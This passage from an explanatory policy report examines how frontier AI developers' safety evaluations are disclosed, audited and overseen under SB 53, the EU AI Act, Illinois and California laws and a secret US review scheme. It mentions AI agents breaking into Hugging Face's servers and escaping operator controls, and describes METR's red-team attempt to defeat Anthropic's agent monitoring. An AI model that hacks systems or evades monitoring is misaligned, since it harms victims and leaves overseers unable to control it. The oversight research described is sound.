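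Most of the indicators cover matters such as water use and payment for licensed data, which have little to do with mandated evaluations. Results on evaluations are more mixed than the average suggests. Companies generally disclose that they evaluated risks and what they found, but often say too little about the method for an outsider to reproduce the result. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a score reflects memorization. Signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about how people may use their models. The scores predate SB 53's entry into force and are best read as a baseline for judging the law.

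*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what 12 companies promise in their frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

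An industry this young will compare badly with nuclear power, and Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural at this stage. To allow for this, they calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where this composite company would score 75% against a median of 20%. The immaturity of evaluation science is a weak excuse for low governance scores, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any advance in that science. The researchers acknowledge that the scores cover written commitments, not conduct. A careful company with a terse framework would therefore score badly. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for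 holding it to account, partly because their wording leaves so much to the company's discretion.

Even a precise commitment is of little use if a developer can drop it without anyone noticing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive framework versions and compared the changes with each developer's public account of the revision. The accounts omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they named the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance of the change. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Across both kinds of omission, developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

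These figures need some caution. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family first coded the entries, Zhu reviewed about a third of them individually, and no second person coded them independently. Repeated runs of the model gave mostly the same results, but they could all share the same mistake. The percentages also depend on how finely a framework is divided into commitments, because splitting one unannounced change into three raises the rate. The direction of the finding seems more reliable than its size, since weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs where Zhu could compare the two.

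Zhu's account of Anthropic shows both good and bad practice. Since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision, showing each changed word. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic also promises to explain material updates within 30 days, in almost the same words as SB 53. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosted them. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept the promises that applied to a model on its release day may therefore have to rely on the company's own description of those promises.

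Zhu proposes that developers list every changed commitment. SB 53 requires only a justification for a material modification, which can explain the revision in general terms without mentioning that a test was removed. The Code comes closer to Zhu's proposal because its changelog must describe how and why a framework has changed, though it need not list each changed commitment. An itemised list would take the developer almost no extra work, since its staff will already know what they changed.

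The new laws may already have made developers write more. In July, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, noted in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. The frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Nobody seems to have scored the transparency reports filed under SB 53 as systematically. Outsiders can't score the full EU Model Reports unless developers publish them.

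A related California law, AB 2013, gives some idea of what to expect. It requires developers to publish information about their training data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted statements once it took effect. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes much of this material as vague. Google, for instance, issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services. The companies met the formal requirement, but readers could learn little from the statements about what was in a particular model's training data.

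### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics of SB 53 think this outcome follows from the law's design. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. Those principles call for demonstrated capabilities, verified compliance and institutions that can verify it, whereas SB 53 has developers disclose what they intend to do. On this view, a better-written framework would help only a little, because nobody would know whether the developer followed it. The developer also has an interest in what its own report concludes.

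Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who defend "trust but verify", reply that lawmakers who act before they have enough evidence may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for it leaves society exposed to serious risks. Disclosure under SB 53 is meant to supply that evidence. They call the law a first step, and they also want stronger evaluation and want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The report discloses that one of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI, though its argument can be judged without considering these moves.

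Both sides want verification, and they differ mainly over how useful disclosure is until verification exists. The defenders can point to the research on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues could show that promises were vague, and Zhu could count the weakened ones, only because developers had published them. But none of these researchers could establish whether a developer had run any of the evaluations it claimed to have run, which is the question the citizen started with. The critics are right that these reports can't answer that question, and more years of the same kind of report won't change that.

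The events of 2026 also exposed a gap in what developers must report. According to the headline of a September *Mission Local* article by Brandon Pho, the law "didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks"; the article is listed in the references of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). Under the statute, an event is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury in certain ways, if a catastrophic risk comes about, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. A model could break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions, and the public would then depend on whatever the developer or the victim chose to publish.

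Some verification may be possible without a new law. A company that has signed the EU Code and also falls under SB 53 publishes one account of a model under SB 53 and sends an unredacted account of the same model to the AI Office. The AI Office could compare the two to check whether the public account leaves out a failed test or describes a version of the model that nobody evaluated. No outsider can currently do this. But Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential, so it might be unable to publish the details of a serious discrepancy.

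## Reports written by the regulator

The AI Office receives Model Reports that the public can't read, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential incident reports. How much of this information reaches the public depends on what the agencies write. They can report on developers, stating which ones did the required evaluations and what went wrong. They can also report on their own performance, such as how many evaluations they ran and which cases they never got to. These two kinds of reporting are easy to confuse. "We completed 40 evaluations" measures the agency's activity, but it doesn't show whether any of the 40 models was dangerous, or how many others the agency should have evaluated and didn't.

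An agency that reports on developers needs a legal right to their records and models, because a developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop when the findings become awkward. It also needs staff who can recognise a half-hearted test, and readers who can challenge its judgement. The developer will usually object if a report is too harsh, but somebody else has to object if it is too lenient, and they need enough information to do so. An agency that reports on itself already has the files and the staff who did the work, but it also has an interest in looking good, so outsiders need access to those files to be able to contradict it.

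### What four public bodies publish

The British and American institutes in the table aren't regulators. They test models with the developers' agreement and can't penalise anyone.

| Body | Access to developers' information | Reports to the public |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers must report incidents and summarise the risks of internal use | Yearly anonymized totals for incidents, from January 2027 |
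| European Commission, through its AI Office | Can demand documents and access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses | No duty to publish the results of an evaluation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers agree to give access | Trends across models, and some results for named models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developers agree to give access | A few evaluations until mid-2026, and since then methods and guidance |

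California's yearly reports will cover incidents, not evaluations, and the statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) requires only anonymized totals. An earlier version of the bill assigned a similar yearly report to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the enacted law, the Attorney General publishes separate yearly totals of employees' reports. Neither document has to include the summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to the Office.

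Anonymity hides more here than it does in statistics on car accidents, because so few companies train models this large. If the first report lists nine incidents, they could all be from one developer whose safeguards are failing, or they could be spread across six developers, which would mean the whole industry has a problem. The Office could show which is the case without naming anyone, by stating how many developers had incidents and the largest number at any one of them. It could also state how it learned of each incident. Members of the public can report incidents too, as Sidley's copy of the bill shows, and if they regularly report ones that developers didn't, developers are probably under-reporting.

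It isn't clear who will judge the developers' submissions. The Office describes the developers' duties on a page about its cybersecurity center, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which suggests that computer security specialists will handle the submissions. They should be able to judge a hacking incident, but might need help with one involving a pathogen. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, how California sorts incident information by urgency is one of the early choices that will shape its system for years.

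The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse access up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can also make a developer's promised remedies binding.

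The Act leaves the procedure for these evaluations, including the choice of experts, to implementing rules, which the Commission published in draft in 2026. The Act itself does not require evaluation findings to be published. Its confidentiality article protects trade secrets, source code and the conduct of inspections, but the Commission could probably publish a short verdict without revealing any of these, for example that it evaluated a named model in October and found the developer's cyber assessment inadequate. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU courts. A citizen who thinks the Commission was too lenient can request the documents under the EU's general access rules, but these have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, so she may never get enough information to make her case.

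The UK AI Security Institute has no comparable powers but publishes more. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five models that it identified only by colors. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A December 2025 report used tests of more than 30 models, mainly to show how fast abilities were growing. The institute has also continued to publish results for named models. All of this depends on developers' goodwill. A company that dislikes a report can withhold its next model, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. The Commission can insist on access but doesn't have to disclose its findings.

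### How many of the American evaluations are public

By May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had reported completing more than 40 evaluations. Reports on at least four are public: the two joint ones from 2024, which the center's predecessor produced, and later evaluations of DeepSeek's models and of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The share is roughly one in ten, but the exact figure is uncertain because there seems to be no public list of the 40, and the center may have released other results less prominently. Some of the evaluations presumably dealt with models that their developers hadn't released, which would be a fair reason to delay publishing the results, but not to withhold them permanently.

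The two later reports both cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so the center could test them without a developer's permission and publish unflattering results without risking a partnership. An American reader could therefore learn more from the government about DeepSeek than about the companies whose unreleased models the center was testing.

Even this limited publishing soon stopped. In June the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports of its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had ended, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The center, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and a budget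 of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will soften the center's findings, while others think being closer to the President could bring it more money.

The center still publishes guidance on how to test models and respond to incidents. In October 2026 it helped write ten voluntary practices for responding when an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). These documents help outsiders judge whether a method is sound, but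 they contain no findings about any developer's model.

Some results now reach the public through a contractor. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the center. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average, with the best reaching about 67%. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. This evidence is useful, but it is Scale's account, and citizens can't learn from it what the government found when it tested a model before release.

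### The secret framework under Executive Order 14409

According to The Next Web, a draft of the American scheme for reviewing models before release would have required a 90-day review and given the government formal authority to evaluate models. President Trump rejected the draft on May 21, 2026, because he thought it might weaken the American lead in AI. The order he signed in June made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days at most. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", organizations that may use the model before everyone else.

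Events in June cast some doubt on how voluntary this was. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued a directive under export-control law that led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models worldwide within 90 minutes, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in federal court in Washington. The department had never used this authority to control access to an AI model before. It lifted the controls on June 30. The directive wasn't part of the new review scheme, but a developer deciding whether to take part would have known that the government could stop a release by other means. De Mooy thinks companies probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

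The agencies finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. On August 3 an unnamed White House official declined to tell reporters what it contained, adding that the government wasn't going to broadcast information "just because things are unclassified." Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) points out that the order classifies only the benchmarking, not the rules of the review.

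Two days after the official's refusal, De Mooy published five questions that any fair version of the framework should answer. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but complains that without published rules, officials can treat each company as they like.

| Question | What De Mooy wants | What the order itself settles |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of ability, a standard of evidence and an account of how the decision is made | Only that cyber abilities count and that the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides |
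| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | A maximum period, then release by default, with written reasons for any decision | Up to 30 days, with no rule on extensions |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | Government and developer choose partners together |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | A written explanation and an appeal to another authority | Nothing |
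| What will the public learn, and when? | Yearly statistics, an unclassified summary for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction | Nothing |

The answer to the last question would also be the government's report on its own performance. A line such as "11 models reviewed, 19 days on average, two released with conditions, none blocked" would show the public whether the scheme works as promised, and would give an attacker almost nothing useful. Under De Mooy's proposal, agencies that failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. Repeated failures would send the scheme back to Congress for renewal.

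The security argument for secrecy is serious. A column in Semafor argues that early access gives the government a head start on cyberattack and defense, which it would want to keep private. Published thresholds might also show a foreign government which abilities American officials consider useful, and a developer could train a model to stay just below them. These are good reasons to hide the tests and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the length of a review or the right to appeal. De Mooy cites a precedent in export control, where the American government published the encryption strengths that required a license but kept its methods of assessment classified. The Semafor column also concedes that people wouldn't trust secret safety tests for drugs or cars. Its writer suspects that the government has little to hide so far because the science is so young. If so, publication would be embarrassing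 rather than dangerous, but nobody outside the government can tell whether this is true.

### The lawsuit

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It also asked who was taking part and on what legal authority. After three weeks, only the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had addressed the request, and it said limited resources would delay its answer. Protect Democracy sued on September 1, asking the court to make the agencies finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

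It argued for speed because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the rules may have governed several decisions by the time anybody reads them. An ordinary request would probably have been too slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall reports that the federal FOIA backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request.

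Protect Democracy also compared the government's silence with the response to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside groups it had invited, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed accounts. An investigation of one known incident is easier to publish than a standing security review, so the comparison is slightly favorable to the companies. But it shows that a report on a serious cyber incident can be published quickly, before every detail is harmless.

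The agencies answered on October 30, and they withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. If that agreement covered only what to search for and when to reply, the government could have kept it and still released nothing. The fullest description comes from a small outlet that summarised the letter and its index, a list that identifies each withheld record and the reason for withholding it (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)). The government listed 30 records with 60 pages in total:

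| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity statute, and privilege |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same statute, and confidential business information |

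The national security ground for withholding the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption protects only properly classified records. Both could still be true, since American rules let an agency classify a document after someone requests it, under extra conditions, and the official may have been speaking loosely. The government's claim that it can't release even part of the framework is harder to accept. The order already announced the 30-day period and the trusted partners, and a seven-page document that puts the order into practice probably repeats some of this. A judge can read the pages privately and order partial release, but courts usually defer to the government on national security, so Protect Democracy may get only fragments. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it reviewed in early November.

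In the index, the government justified withholding the 28 messages by explaining that it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This partly answers De Mooy's question about early access, since it suggests that organizations get access by being a developer's customer. A university or small company without such a contract might never be considered. The government also identified the draft order as its record on legal authority, but withheld it partly because it contains discussion with government lawyers. Readers therefore still can't tell what law, if any, supports the scheme beyond the President's order.

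### Checking the White House's progress claims in 2024

Governments have published progress reports on AI before, and outsiders have tried to check them. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave federal agencies about 150 tasks, according to Stanford University researchers who built a public tracker. On January 29, 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. The researchers then looked for public evidence and could confirm some of the completions, but for others they found only the White House's statement.

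Whether the public could check that a task had been done depended mostly on whether the task produced something people could see. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot program to share computing power with researchers, and anyone could visit its website and apply. The Commerce Department published the text of its proposed rule on foreign customers of cloud computing companies. But the White House also announced that the Commerce Department had used emergency powers to make developers report their safety tests, and that nine agencies had submitted assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure. The public saw neither the developers' reports nor the assessments.

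The tasks closest to mandated evaluation were thus among the hardest for an outsider to verify. Missing evidence doesn't prove that an agency skipped the work, and the developers' test reports may well have contained details that should have stayed confidential. But the White House could still have said how many developers had reported and when. Such reporting is also fragile. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duties that the researchers had been tracking.

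### Who reports on the regulator

Outside researchers can check only what an agency publishes. Some public bodies, including legislative committees, audit offices and inspectors general, can also demand the agency's own files. They could therefore determine whether the agency did what it claimed, which the Stanford researchers couldn't.

Committees can act fastest, as the August questions about the American center's missing reports show, but a committee usually needs its majority's support to force an answer. Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress hadn't seen the rules of the review under Executive Order 14409. De Mooy mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill still only proposed when she wrote in August, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. In California, the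 Legislature could ask for more detail if it finds the yearly totals inadequate.

Audit offices are slower but can examine records that a committee would struggle to understand. The Government Accountability Office does this for Congress, the National Audit Office for the British Parliament, and the European Court of Auditors for the EU's institutions. California's State Auditor has a legal right to the records of state agencies, including confidential ones. She could count the incident reports that the Office of Emergency Services received and investigated, and check the counts against its published totals, without naming a developer. Auditors will need technical help to judge whether an agency's tests were any good, and the agencies will need technical help too. The Brennan Center notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies carrying out the 2026 order,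 has lost a third of its staff.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and to report to the European Parliament and the member states. This review is welcome, but the Commission will be assessing part of itself. An independent audit alongside it would be more convincing, especially on whether the Office has used its power to evaluate models often enough.

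In the United States, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the Treasury each have an inspector general. The White House has none, and it includes the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is withholding the framework. The independence of inspectors general is also insecure, since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, under an accord with the White House (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)), but these auditors will examine the companies, not the government. The NSA's inspector general is probably best placed to examine the government's work. That office can read the classified tests, and it could publish how many models the agency reviewed, how many reviews ran past 30 days, and whether the agency gave written reasons, while keeping the tests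 secret.

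## Independent audits and embedded assessments

Developers know which evaluations they ran but have an interest in how the results look. Regulators have less at stake, but they often lack the records or have no duty to publish what they learn. An outside assessor could in principle have good access and no stake in the result. The term "independent" is used for nearly all such assessors in laws and company announcements, though their arrangements differ widely.

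An assessor's independence depends on who selects it, pays it, sets the scope of its work, grants it access, and controls publication. Suppose the developer that has finished 14 of its 20 promised evaluations hires an outside laboratory to check its work. It could pick a laboratory known for lenient reports, or hint that next year's contract depends on this year's findings. It could define the scope as "evaluations completed by March 31", which would keep the six unfinished ones out of the report without any false statement. It could accept a wide scope and then refuse to hand over the test logs. Or it could give the laboratory everything it asked for and publish only two reassuring sentences from the 60-page report.

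A developer can spoil an assessment by controlling one of these decisions, but it doesn't necessarily have to be excluded from all of them. Paying for the assessment, for example, does much less damage if someone else picks the assessor and the assessor can publish without permission, because the developer then has little opportunity to reward a lenient report.

### Who decides under the new laws

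| Decision | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Developer | Developer, if it wants a verifier designated by the state | Client, but only from registered auditors after 2028 | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Usually the developer, at market rates; the fee can't depend on the result | Usually the client; reasonable compensation is allowed | Left open |
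| Who sets the scope | The statute | Developer and verifier, by agreement | Client and auditor, by agreement | The Code, applied to the risks the developer has identified |
| Who grants access | Developer, which must provide all materials reasonably necessary | Developer, by agreement | Client, but the auditor must report any material gaps | Developer, which must describe the access in its Model Report |
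| Who controls publication | Developer, which must publish the report with redactions | No duty to publish findings | Client, with no duty to publish | Developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| Status, December 2026 | Enacted; audits begin January 1, 2028 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with criteria due a year later | Enacted; registration compulsory from January 1, 2029 | In use; signing is voluntary |

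Illinois goes furthest. The Senate-passed text of its bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be demonstrably competent, which includes having employed or contracted with people who understand frontier model safety. This should be the text that Governor Pritzker signed, because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendment to the bill, which the House passed 110 to 0.

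These rules deal with bribery better than with an auditor's financial dependence on the developer. A developer can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can hire a different firm the following year without explaining why. Few companies are large enough to need such an audit, so an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its business in this field. Experiments in other industries suggest that such pressure affects what auditors report. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm. If a member of the audit team owns shares in the developer, the report must disclose the conflict, but the text doesn't clearly disqualify that person.

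The Illinois Act limits the audit to compliance with its section on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. This is somewhat narrower than the description in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), which says the audit covers compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section. An auditor may still examine how the developer handles incidents, because the framework must cover that, but the Act doesn't clearly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

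An audit of compliance also can't be stricter than the commitments it checks, so a developer with a vague framework will probably get a clean report. The law doesn't require auditors to assess whether the tests were any good. It gives them a right to "materials", but it's unclear whether this includes the model itself.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The report must name the people who did the audit and describe their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw. Evaluation reports have usually left out conflicts of interest, so the law's requirement to disclose them is a clear improvement.

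Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with redactions allowed on the same grounds as in California. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the developer may apply the same redactions if the Attorney General asks to see the report. Only the auditor and the developer are therefore certain to have read the whole report. The Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so legislators could have avoided this by giving the state the full version.

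The first reports may also be slow to arrive. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day in January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have almost nothing to check. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Citizens may not be able to read an audit report until 2029, although six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026.

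### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two laws on auditing in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show that it is competent and describe the benchmarks and methods it will use. When setting the criteria, the agency must consider whether the applicant is free of the assessed company's control. It must also set up procedures for suspending verifiers that misrepresent themselves or have serious conflicts of interest.

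A verifier must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding. The law doesn't require it to share its findings with anyone except its client, so a legislator could read the report without learning whether any model had passed. The law establishes a list of organizations that could carry out independent evaluations of AI, although the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, describes it in a California State Senate press release as establishing the evaluations themselves.

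Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. In one version, certification was a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage caused by a model. Legislators then weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This removed the danger that developers could buy legal protection from the most lenient certifier, but it also removed most of the incentive to take part. A developer may still want a certificate to reassure its customers or insurers.

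The other law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors from checking their own work. It also bars people from an audit if they had a major role in its subject matter as employees of the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final text only requires them to wait until the audit is over, so an auditor who hopes for such a job still has a reason to be lenient.

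The most useful provision requires the auditor to state which matters within the scope it didn't assess and to describe any material gaps in its evidence or access. An auditor that never saw the test logs would have to disclose that, but the report is addressed to the developer, which needn't publish it. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, although they will seldom have read the audit. The auditor's employees are more likely to know of a problem, and AB 1405 protects them if they report it.

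Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This should bring experienced firms into the market quickly. Those firms know how to test whether a company's controls work, but they will need to hire people who can tell a thorough cyber evaluation from a superficial one.

### External evaluators in Europe, and pending proposals

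The EU Code is the only one of these arrangements that already applies to developers. It requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues) test their models, whereas an Illinois auditor might never examine the model itself. Signatories are exempt from the EU requirement if their model is as safe as a suitable reference model, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and didn't find one.

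The exception for an unsuccessful search is reasonable while so few qualified evaluators exist. But it gives a developer little reason to help the field grow, since a shortage of evaluators excuses the developer from being tested. Much will depend on how closely the AI Office examines the developer's account of its search. Outsiders can't examine it, because it goes into a Model Report they don't see.

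In the United States, the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would fill a gap in the state laws by adding a yearly review of auditors' independence. Illinois relies on auditors to describe their own conflicts, and under AB 1405 California investigates auditors after someone has complained. An auditor can become dependent on one client over several years without doing anything that would prompt a complaint, and a regular review would be more likely to detect this.

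Further changes in California may come from Governor Newsom's order of September 18, 2026, which called for recommendations within two months. That deadline passed in mid-November, and it isn't clear whether the recommendations have been published.

### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can see very different evidence and both conclude that a developer complied with its framework. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organization.

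The examples in the table apply the levels to a developer's hypothetical claim that it ran a cyber evaluation on the model version it later released.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | How the auditor might check the claim | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company, about a particular system | Test the released model and read the developer's account of its own test | The best of current practice |
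| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Read the test logs, interview the engineers who ran the test, and examine the records of the decision to release | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Still fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems and processes | Trace the model from training to release and compare the logs with separate records of computing use | Not yet feasible |
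| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Establish that the logs are genuine and complete, and that nobody has hidden another version | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI, and they want research and trials to make the two highest levels possible. The scale is useful mainly because it shows how little a clean report can mean, since a Level 1 auditor could approve a developer that had carefully falsified its records without doing anything wrong. The levels measure how hard an auditor is to fool, not how safe the developer is, so a developer that fails a Level 2 audit may well be safer than one that passes at Level 1.

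An Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into the scale. The auditor will examine internal controls across the company, as at Level 2, but might not test any models. The Act requires the auditor to describe its methods and the information it saw, so a knowledgeable reader could estimate the level, but it would be easier if the auditor had to state it.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If so, a yearly audit like the one in Illinois is better suited to things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, than to the behavior of a particular model.

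The many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or certify products and could gain from greater demand for audits. Their claim that auditing is urgently needed therefore calls for some caution, but they also propose strict controls on auditors. These include standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. An "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The contributors also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

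### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

Embedded assessments give outside evaluators employee-like access. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the monitoring system meant to flag harmful actions by the company's own AI agents. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor, often with little supervision.

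The evaluator, whose job was to try to defeat the monitoring, found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which allowed agents' activity to go unmonitored. Anthropic fixed one such weakness less than 24 hours after METR identified it. METR described some of the weaknesses as "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that an evaluator inside the company can find things that an outside one would miss.

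The evaluator's three-week review is weaker evidence about the safety of Anthropic's agents. The evaluator examined only some of the monitoring systems, and finding several faults doesn't show how many remain. No one had Anthropic's own staff spend three weeks on the same search for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the evaluator's independence and how much from the extra time.

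The terms also left much to Anthropic's discretion. This was a single engagement, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. As Charnock and colleagues point out, a developer that can choose when to be assessed may invite evaluators when it expects a favorable result. METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a fault. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, so the need for such a procedure didn't become urgent, but it might at a developer with more to hide.

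METR and Redwood Research's July and August investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the only other embedded assessment of a frontier developer before the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host more.

### A questionnaire for four companies

METR used a less intensive method for its *Frontier Risk Report*, also from 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and how they monitor it. Their answers included non-public information. The report also covers tests of the developers' internal models and includes findings from the Anthropic pilot.

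A questionnaire lets a small staff cover several companies and compare their answers, but it is less good at detecting false ones. A company may honestly believe that its monitors cover all its agents, as Anthropic might have before March, and only someone who tries to evade the monitors will discover that they don't. The pilot and the questionnaire therefore work best together, with evaluators using the answers to choose which claims to test.

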